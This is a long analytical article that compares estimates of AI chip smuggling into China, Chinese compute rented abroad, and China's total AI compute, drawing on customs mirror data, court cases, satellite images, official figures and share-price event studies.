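The resale estimate builds on a paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Their median estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. They assumed that 38 to 150 sellers were active, because The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 and confirmed 25 of them. They also assumed that each seller sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

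Multiplying typical values from those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips a year each, gives 118,000 chips. The result falls below 8,000 if both values are at the low end of their ranges and rises to 1.8 million if both are at the high end. Grunewald and Fist also gave a 20% chance that cloud companies were diverting chips on a large scale, so some runs of their simulation add those chips to the total.

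Sales per seller are the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist found that press reports implied an average of about 200 chips per seller a year, the bottom of their range. With 75 sellers, that average would give only 15,000 chips, about a ninth of their median estimate. Their range extends higher because reporters had also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. A few such orders can exceed the yearly sales of dozens of small sellers, but Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that journalists are also more likely to hear about large orders.

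As a check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who mentioned their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applied to all the listings, those averages imply nearly 100,000 chips. That is the same order of magnitude as the model's median, but it is the stock at one moment, while the model estimates a year's sales. The listings are much better evidence that a market exists than of its size, because some may be fake and several brokers may advertise the same chips.

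Epoch AI kept the CNAS range for the number of sellers in 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when Washington was blocking the H20. The Financial Times had reported that Chinese buyers obtained more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period, almost $400 million of them from one seller. Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers and scaled up the total to cover the rest. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

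Epoch AI also splits its totals into quarters, but the 2024 split is in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier. The rise during 2024 is therefore assumed, so it can't show whether smuggling responded to a particular rule.

### Why the average is closer to the higher estimate

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, weighting the diversion estimate more heavily because court documents often give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000 despite the weighting, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values.

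For example, suppose two independent estimates can each be 300,000, 600,000 or 1.2 million, with equal probability, so both have a median of 600,000. There are nine equally likely pairs, whose averages are 300,000, 450,000 (twice), 600,000, 750,000 (twice), 900,000 (twice) and 1.2 million. The median of these averages is 750,000, although each estimate still has a median of 600,000. The chance of the highest value also falls from one in three to one in nine, which is why averaging narrows the interval.

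Averaging the two estimates narrows the range, which makes sense if their errors are independent and tend to cancel out. But the errors probably overlap, because five cases in the diversion list also appear in the evidence for resale. If Epoch AI had instead drawn each result from one estimate or the other, the median would be between 530,000 and 700,000, and the 90% interval would start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million. The published lower bound is therefore as high as 290,000 partly because of the averaging.

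### Three models with shared inputs

ChinaTalk also estimated smuggling, using the CNAS result for 2024 and its own simulation for 2025. The table shows medians and 90% intervals from Epoch AI's comparison of the estimates.

| Period | Estimate | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
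| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Across 2024 and 2025, Epoch AI estimates 23% more smuggled chips than the other two models and 47% more compute. The gap in compute is larger because Epoch AI assumes a newer mix of chips, with fewer A100s in 2024 and Blackwell chips making up about half of the 2025 total. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 counts every chip in the CNAS estimate as a full H100. Using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure would lower that total to 415,000.

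The fairly close medians are weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales. All three relied on a handful of investigations by the same newspapers, and both 2026 models used the Supermicro indictment. If the typical seller sells 200 chips a year instead of 1,500, all three estimates are too high. Epoch AI's diversion estimate is the most independent part because it starts from named cases, but it depends on the guess about detection. The intervals are also so wide that they would overlap even if the medians differed by a factor of two or three.

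In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist forecast a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if there was a concerted effort to smuggle them. Their later median estimate is 11 times as high. Some of the increase reflects evidence of larger orders, but it also shows how much a careful estimate can change when there are few data.

### What a new case does to the estimate

ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before news of the Supermicro indictment. Afterwards, the author raised the model's lower bound, and the median rose 30% to 312,000. That one case could change the estimate so much is worrying, especially since ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is proportionally less than half as wide as Epoch AI's.

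A new case shouldn't automatically raise the estimated total, because these models already include an allowance for undiscovered smuggling. If the chips were part of that allowance, the detected share goes up and the total stays the same. The total should rise only if the case is larger than the model predicted. ChinaTalk's change was defensible, since $2.5 billion in a single alleged scheme makes the lowest totals hard to believe, but the size of the change was a judgement.

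The same problem came up on a larger scale in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, The Information reported that a network of companies connected to Megaspeed had helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. If all of them arrived by the end of 2025, they would add up to almost as much compute as Epoch AI's entire list of cases. Replacing Megaspeed's 55,000 H100e with these chips in the rough calculation above, while keeping the detection rate at 25%, would double the total to 1.2 million. But the total could stay at 611,000 if the detection rate was 49%. The report alone can't show which total is closer to the truth.

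The claim is also unconfirmed. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that Reuters could not verify it, and that the report describes both physical shipments and chip rentals in South-East Asia. The price is plausible, at about $31,000 per chip ($7.5 billion for 240,000 chips). The chip types are harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's assumption that four-fifths of Megaspeed's missing chips were Blackwells. The two figures may describe largely different chips, in which case it would be wrong to replace one with the other.

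Larger sums have been reported since. Dnews' *Θυγατρική της Alibaba συνδέεται με συμφωνίες δισεκατομμυρίων δολαρίων με τη Megaspeed* reports that Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records of contracts worth $13.3 billion. The records don't show that the hardware reached China, and some of the largest entries are for computing services for a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Counting the whole sum as smuggling would treat contracts as deliveries and rented chips as smuggled ones.

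Evidence about individual machines is firmer. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg story, describes loan filings that gave the serial number of a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the manufacturer, then traced the rack to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). This is strong evidence for one rack, partly because a lender has good reason to check that its collateral exists. Analysts could help to estimate the detection rate by searching such filings systematically and counting how many of the machines in them already appear in known cases.

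### Two countries' records of the same trade

Customs statistics don't depend on what prosecutors or reporters happen to find. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China an import. Statisticians call these two records mirror data, and a large difference between them suggests that at least one is wrong.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling would fit this pattern because a smuggler wants to keep a shipment out of Malaysia's records but has less reason to hide it from Chinese customs.

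If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent perhaps 130,000 to 180,000 H100e, or between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's estimated total of 660,000. The lower figure assumes $25,000 per H100, and the higher one uses the ratio of value to compute in the Supermicro case. But Chinese import values may include the smugglers' mark-up, and Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's. At double the price, the gap would represent half as much compute. Analysts also cannot add the gap to the 660,000, because some of the same chips may appear in the court cases.

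The gap could also have several innocent explanations. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next. If a company assembles an ordinary server in Malaysia and sells it to China through Hong Kong, Chinese customs may list it as Malaysian while Malaysia lists an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia makes a lot of servers. According to TrendForce, Supermicro's new capacity in the state of Johor can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. At an assumed $200,000 a rack, about three months of full output would equal the whole gap, although there is no evidence that that many racks went to China.

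Re-exports cause similar problems. Some countries omit goods that only pass through a free-trade zone from their export figures, even when the shipment is legal. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) notes that trade data refer to products crossing borders, which can make chip statistics look odd. For example, the United States has a surplus in chip trade with South Korea, one of the world's most important chipmakers.

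Differences in valuation can explain much less. Import figures normally include freight and insurance, while export figures don't. Even if those costs added 10%, they would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to only $0.66 billion.

Product codes may matter more, because the international customs heading for computers, 8471, covers both laptops and AI servers, and analysts must use narrower subheadings to separate them. If Malaysian exporters and Chinese importers put the same machine under different codes, the server figures will show a gap even though both countries recorded the sale. Analysts can test this by comparing the two countries' figures for total computer trade with each other. If misclassification is the cause, the gap should largely disappear in the total.

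Mirror gaps are also common in trade unrelated to chip smuggling. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds that the gap between American and Chinese records of China's exports to the United States grew by $25 billion in one year, partly because American records understate imports. It compares the gap with its average before the 2018 trade war, which is a better guide than the raw difference. The equivalent test for Malaysia is whether the gap was much smaller before the chip controls and grew when they became stricter. Routine errors are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference, so smuggling probably accounts for a good part of it, but the $3.2 billion gap does not measure the value of smuggled chips.

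The gap isn't an upper limit either, because mirror data miss chips that travel through other countries and any shipment that both countries record wrongly. Seizures are little help in estimating the missing amount. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, Malaysian customs has linked one suspected network to seizures worth just over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the gap. Epoch AI's list of cases leaves out failed attempts like these because the chips never reached China.

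### Single shipments and national totals

Estimates from more detailed trade records are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, looked for individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It found 50 between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. That is 0.4% of the gap in Epoch AI's study, mainly because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

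Even these records need interpretation. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one company accounted for $8.7 million on a single day in March 2025, which is almost two-thirds of the total. Some high-value shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost. Chips may also go to Vietnam for testing, which is a normal part of production.

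Analysts sometimes look further up the supply chain, at what Taiwan ships to Malaysia. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the category that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. The figures raised suspicion, but Malaysia was also building data centres rapidly, and buyers had reason to order early because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in May. Secondary reports of these data also need checking, because they can disagree. TrendForce puts Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts them at $1.87 billion, and both cite the same Taiwanese agency.

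Epoch AI describes its AI Chip Imports explorer, introduced in October 2026, as an open database that combines global customs data with domestic production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Production data are essential for China because a Huawei chip that a Chinese company buys never crosses a border. Epoch AI estimates that China accounts for about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, including the chips it makes itself.

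The basic sum behind an estimate of this kind is:

compute added in a country = imports − re-exports + domestic production that stays in the country

Customs officials record the value of goods and their broad category, so an analyst has to decide which goods contain AI chips and how much compute a dollar buys. Suppose a country with no chip industry imports $10 billion of AI servers and records $4 billion of re-exports. At $25,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), the remaining $6 billion implies that 240,000 H100e stayed in the country. If another $2 billion of servers left unrecorded, that estimate is 80,000 H100e too high. If those servers went to China and Chinese customs didn't record them either, the estimate for China is too low by the same amount.

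The assumed price can cause errors of similar size. At $30,000 per H100e, the same $6 billion would buy only 200,000 H100e. Newer chips usually provide more compute per dollar, so an analyst who used one price for every year would undercount compute in the countries that bought most recently. Servers that Chinese companies rent in Johor count towards Malaysia's total.

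## Rented computing power abroad and checks on the national total

Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad does not appear in any count of chips sold to China, made there or smuggled in. Cloud customers use the chips over the internet without needing physical access to them (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Carnegie also described these rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit, although it did so in May 2026, six months before BIS's rule on rented computing power. Renters had less to hide than smugglers, but cloud contracts are private and no law required providers to report who their customers were. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would give a figure.

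### From known contracts to an estimate

Researchers start with publicly known deals. Tencent's contract with a Japanese provider was worth $1.2 billion and covered 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. That is about 35,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), so reaching a million would take roughly 30 such deals. Other leases are much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* lists Tencent's deal with Oracle among them. That deal failed, but it would have added 230,000 H100e if all the chips were B200s, and an analyst who counted signed contracts in October would have included it. Many contracts also run for five to seven years and reserve capacity that the provider has yet to build.

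ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate uses a Monte Carlo simulation, with a range for each known cluster that Chinese companies have built or leased abroad. The range is narrow where the number of chips is confirmed, as at a site used by the company INF Tech. It is wide for the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the largest uncertainty among the known sites. ChinaTalk adds ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and then applies a multiplier to allow for undiscovered rentals. The median is 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

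The multiplier works like the detection rate in estimates of smuggling. A known 600,000 H100e becomes 800,000 if researchers have found three-quarters of the total, and 1.2 million if they have found half. ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese customers approaching neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, but doesn't know how many neoclouds accepted. The multiplier has to account for any deals they made.

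King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, avoided the multiplier by giving two bounds. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates the leading chip designers sold between 2022 and 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out compute leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what American frontier labs use leaves 11 million. Sorting through the smaller buyers lowers the total to about 9 million. China could reach that bound only by renting every chip available to rent. The lower bound of 670,000 adds up reported rentals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

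King's article also says that renting even a modest share of American cloud compute could increase China's AI compute by over 60%. If the rentals amount to 670,000 H100e, that implies a starting total of about 1.1 million, which excludes smuggled chips. The same rentals would add 37% to the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

The table compares the main estimates. The Straits Times gives the shares and projections from Hutong Research and IFP, and the totals behind IFP's shares come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

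| Estimate | Date it refers to | Rented compute, H100e | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | 36% |
| King | May 2026 | 0.67–9 million | – |
| Hutong | November 2026 | – | about 30% |
| ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* | November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 20% |
| IFP projection | End of 2026 | 1 million | 22% |
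| IFP projection | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of China's computing power fell from over a third to a fifth in seven months, but its estimate of the amount rented rose. If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, twice the April figure. Some of that growth is real, since Huawei and others kept making chips, and some may come from ChinaTalk's switch to a new model. Hutong's estimate of 30% is hard to compare with these figures because the firm has published no total. It would mean 1.4 million rented H100e using IFP's total for 2026, or 1.8 million using the total implied by ChinaTalk's figures.

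ChinaTalk's April and November estimates are somewhat inconsistent. The November article reports that sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added 700,000 H100e between January and October. Subtracting that from the November estimate of 1.2 million leaves only 500,000 for the start of the year. Even if Chinese companies use just two-thirds of the new capacity, the January figure would be about 730,000. April's median of just over a million was therefore probably too high for its date, or November's figure is too low.

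Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which owns the two largest, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk infers is ByteDance. The inference is a good one, but a mistake about the tenants of one building could change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of H100e.

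IFP made its projection in October, before the new rule, so its figure of 2.8 million for 2027 can serve as a rough counterfactual for what the rule might prevent. The figure is probably somewhat high. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, equal to over 60% of the growth IFP projected, but BIS returned the applications without action. Some of that growth might therefore not have happened even without the rule. IFP also used the projection to argue for tighter limits on cloud access.

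### Whether labs can train on rented chips

In April, ChinaTalk wrote that Chinese companies probably couldn't use this compute for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader correctly objected in the comments that distance from China is not much of a barrier. The chips have to exchange results very quickly during training, but they are all in the same building. The lab in China only has to upload the data and monitor the run. The reader thought Chinese rules against sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

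By November, ChinaTalk treated rented clusters as a core part of the training supply. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. Chinese companies can't legally buy Blackwells, so the labs must have rented them or used smuggled ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up a fifth of the national total but a third of the compute suitable for frontier training, which it defines as clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Losing rented compute would therefore hurt training more than its share of the national total suggests.

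### Adding up the four channels

ChinaTalk's April total combines rented compute with three kinds of chips inside China.

| Channel | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

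The ends of the interval for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends. An interval that wide would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction at once. If their errors were independent, some would cancel out, and a rough calculation gives a narrower interval of 2.2 million to 4 million. However, the wider interval may better reflect the uncertainty, since ChinaTalk says it is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

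Some chips could also be counted twice. Megaspeed, for example, features both in smuggling cases and in reports about rentals, so a researcher who doesn't know where its chips are could easily include them in two rows. The rows also leave out some chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies have bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026 to make up for the shortage. These cards are mainly useful for simpler inference work, such as processing prompts, but they free better chips for other tasks. ChinaTalk makes no deduction for chips that have worn out, which raises its estimate.

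### Working backwards from demand

The day after publishing this count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different author, who calculated how many chips Chinese companies would need for what they do with AI. The two authors compared numbers only after both had finished.

For inference, the second author added up the compute needed for chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses. Business customers were the largest item, at about 50,000 H100e, assuming Chinese demand was 40% of American demand. Perhaps 300 million casual users needed only about 1,000. Recommendation feeds needed 30,000. The author put surveillance, military and industrial systems together at 45,000, but trusted this number least. The total was 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are idle when demand is low, so the author assumed 55% were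 busy at any moment, which means companies need about 431,000.

The author calculated training needs differently, starting from DeepSeek's disclosure that one run of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s. The author raised this figure by half, assuming that Chinese labs understate their compute, and used it to estimate that five large labs, ten medium-sized ones and several state users need a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training chip is in use for four months a year and busy 80% of that time, it provides 2,336 hours, so the country needs about 128,000 H100e for training.

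The last step was to allow for chips in transit, in reserve or not yet running, by assuming that only 20% of China's whole fleet is in use at any moment:

237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000 = about 558,000 H100e

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = about 2.8 million H100e

This matches the supply-side total almost perfectly, but mostly because of the 20% assumption. The author considered anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. That range covers most of the supply-side interval, so the two methods would have seemed to agree on almost any total in it.

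Dividing the 558,000 by 20% also corrects for some of the same idleness twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because the author divided by 55% for inference and allowed for eight idle months a year in training. The author defines the 20% as the share of all chips running at a given moment, so it accounts for idle chips too. The number to divide by 20% is the compute actually running, which is 237,000 for inference plus an average of about 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the year). The table shows both versions.

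| Share of the fleet in use | ChinaTalk's total, H100e | Total without the double correction, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

Under the author's central assumption, the corrected total is half the supply-side estimate. It isn't clear that the two should match, though, because the 20% applies to every chip China has ever bought, while more than a third of the supply-side total consists of chips China rents.

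The shortage of chips is another reason to doubt that only 20% are in use. Tom's Hardware puts China's supply of AI chips in 2026 at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million, and companies are paying heavily for capacity abroad. They would be unlikely to leave four-fifths of their chips unused. Some chips could still be idle, because new ones take months to install and a lab can't easily train on an old chip in somebody else's half-empty data centre. But if 40% of the fleet was in use, even ChinaTalk's original calculation would give only 1.4 million.

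The most useful number in the exercise may be 558,000. If the list of workloads is about right, China must have at least that much compute. This rules out very low estimates but doesn't help analysts choose between 2 million and 4 million.

### Estimating a data centre's compute from above

Researchers can use satellite images to check parts of the national total without relying on companies or customs officials. Epoch AI used them to study a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs enough cooling capacity to match its power supply. Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units visible in the images, worked out how much heat they could remove, and converted that to electrical power and then to a number of chips.

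Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that four buildings at the site had dense cooling, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. The site's substation could supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, figures close enough to suggest that the estimate of the site's capacity is sound.

Researchers also have to work out which buildings are running. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), spinning cooling fans showed up as coloured streaks in some satellite images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI used these streaks, along with water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked in front, to date the opening of the first building to June 2025, the second to May 2026 and the third to August 2026. The site's estimated compute rose from 19,000 to 41,000 and then to 81,000 H100e.

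The images can't show how many of the racks are in use. Epoch AI assumes about 76%, the rate reported for the surrounding district. If Huawei were using every rack, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000.

The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI thinks the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, using 170 megawatts. Xataka cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a building with the same cooling but filled with those chips would have roughly 200,000 H100e. Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI inferred the mix from Huawei's chip sales and the usual delay between sale and installation. The satellite estimate therefore isn't fully independent of the chip counts it might otherwise check.

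Horinger may be Huawei's largest site in China, yet it has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. It also has only about 3% of the compute in ChinaTalk's April total for China, so researchers would have to examine dozens of sites to check the national figure this way. The method only partly helps with rented compute, because an image of a data centre in Johor shows its size and whether it is running, but not who the tenant is.

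### Five, ten or fourteen percent of the world's compute

Published figures for China's share of world AI compute range from 5% to 15%, but most are compatible because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips but not smuggled or rented ones. Epoch AI's study of smuggling gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents, about a third of China's total. This implies that around 2 million are located in China, or 10% of the world's 20 million. ChinaTalk's figure of an eighth also includes rented compute.

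ChinaTalk's own numbers can reproduce most of this range in one calculation.

| What counts as China's | Running total, H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus chips from smaller Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Plus compute rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14.2% |

The last figure is closer to a seventh than an eighth, so ChinaTalk rounded down. The world total needs little adjustment from row to row, because it already includes smuggled Nvidia chips and those that Chinese companies rent. It omits only the smaller Chinese chipmakers, which would add about 1%.

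The right share to use depends on the question. A chip that ByteDance rents from an American company in Johor counts toward America's total by ownership, Malaysia's by location and China's by use. Counting by use is most relevant to what Chinese labs can train, while counting by location is better for estimating how much compute China would keep if Washington cut off all foreign access. Figures from different rows aren't comparable, so the 5% for 2025 and a later 14% from another row would not show that China's share had nearly tripled.

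The older figure of 15% doesn't belong in this sequence because it covers only large clusters that researchers had been able to identify, while the table covers all chips sold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China had 15% of the performance in a dataset of AI supercomputers, and the United States about 75%. The figure's closeness to 14.2% is a coincidence. People still cite it as a share of all compute. For example, Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives China roughly 15% of global AI compute and the United States about 70%.

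IFP's comparison, which uses yet another basis, gives the United States about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China, according to ServerNews. Sixteen times IFP's Chinese total of 4.6 million H100e would be 74 million, more than the estimates so far imply the whole world will have by the end of 2026, so the ratio must use a narrower measure than the total.

### Official Chinese totals

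China's government publishes its own national figures for AI compute in exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of operations a second. Tao notes that the June 2025 figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does at half its 8-bit speed. One exaflop is therefore about 1,010 H100e. The figure for the end of 2025 comes from a government speech that a reader linked below ChinaTalk's first article. The June and July 2026 figures come from ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). The latest figure comes from a Bulgarian report, 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса до 2030 г.*

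| Date | Official total, EFLOPS | H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| July 2026 | over 2,450 | over 2.48 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The figure for December 2025 lends some support to the chip counts, because it falls between ChinaTalk's totals for China without smuggled chips (1.37 million) and with them (1.82 million). Officials presumably collect their data from data centres instead of dividing Nvidia's revenue by a price, so the figure is a more independent check than ChinaTalk's demand-side calculation. It can't confirm any particular amount of smuggling, because the gap between the two totals is well within the other errors.

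The outside estimates and the official total agree less closely in 2026. IFP's projection for the end of the year implies 3.6 million H100e inside China after subtracting rentals, and ChinaTalk's November figures imply about 4.8 million. The official total in September was 2.6 million, and three months of growth would close only part of the gap. Officials may leave out smuggled chips and chips still in warehouses, or the outside estimates may be too high.

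The official series also has some odd jumps. The September 2026 total was 146% higher than a year earlier, which puts September 2025 at about 1,054 exaflops. To reach 1,590 by December, China would have had to add the equivalent of 540,000 H100s in three months, more than three-quarters of ChinaTalk's estimate of Huawei's output over two years. A change in definition or a late batch of reports is a more likely explanation. The June and July 2026 figures come from different agencies, the industry ministry and the planning commission, which may also count differently.

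Market researchers' totals don't settle the matter. IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies 1,371 exaflops for 2025, 14% below the official number. The official total had already passed the 2026 forecast by September.

Comparisons with other countries are even harder, partly because the United States publishes no national total. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares China's official total with its entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. Most of the difference has nothing to do with hidden computers, because the ranking uses much more precise arithmetic than the official total and includes only machines whose owners submit them.

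The official count of centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each would be easier to check. In September 2026 China had 52 of them, which together must have at least 520,000 chips. If the government published their locations, researchers could examine each one as Epoch AI examined Horinger.

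## Share prices, chip prices and statistical studies of firms

Economists can look for the damage that controls do to prices and company accounts instead of counting chips. When a control takes effect, investors revalue the companies involved, buyers of banned chips pay more, and affected firms may sell less or change their research. Economists have well-tested methods for separating these changes from ordinary fluctuations, but most of their studies concern the Entity List, which restricts sales to named companies, rather than the chip rules of October 2022.

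### Share prices after an announcement

An event study estimates how much an announcement moved a share price. Researchers first use older data to work out how the share usually moves with the market, and then calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market's movement

Suppose a share usually moves 1.5 times as far as the market. If the market falls 2% on the day of an announcement and the share falls 5%, the predicted return is −3% and the abnormal return is −2%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the daily abnormal returns over a longer window.

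*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, applied this method to American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. The sample has 250 events between 2010 and 2022 and covers 156 suppliers, whose shares were tracked from ten days before the announcement to 20 days after it. The average supplier had an abnormal return of −2.5%, a loss of $857 million, which multiplied by 156 gives a total of about $130 billion. There was no clear sign that the news had leaked, as the abnormal return over the ten days before the announcement was −0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5% to 0.3%.

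The fall suggests that investors expected the suppliers to lose sales they couldn't easily replace. The suppliers' accounts support this, since their revenue fell by 8.6% compared with similar companies. But the Chinese customers may have lost much less. Crosignani and colleagues also found that the targeted Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. An American company can permanently lose a customer that finds a new supplier fairly quickly, although the replacement may be worse.

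Some of the $130 billion may also have been temporary. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up study of mutual funds, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli (2025) found an abnormal return of −3.6%, mostly within five days. Active funds immediately sold the affected shares, along with shares in other companies that export to China. Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli add in a newer summary that the affected shares later recovered, and one explanation they offer is that the selling pressure faded. If so, part of the original fall reflected funds rushing to sell rather than a forecast of lost profits.

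### Reactions to the November 2026 rule

The day after BIS filed its rule on rented computing power, Alibaba's shares fell 5%, Tencent's fell 3% and shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose 7%, according to Latiff and Kok in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. Shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure, each fell nearly 20%.

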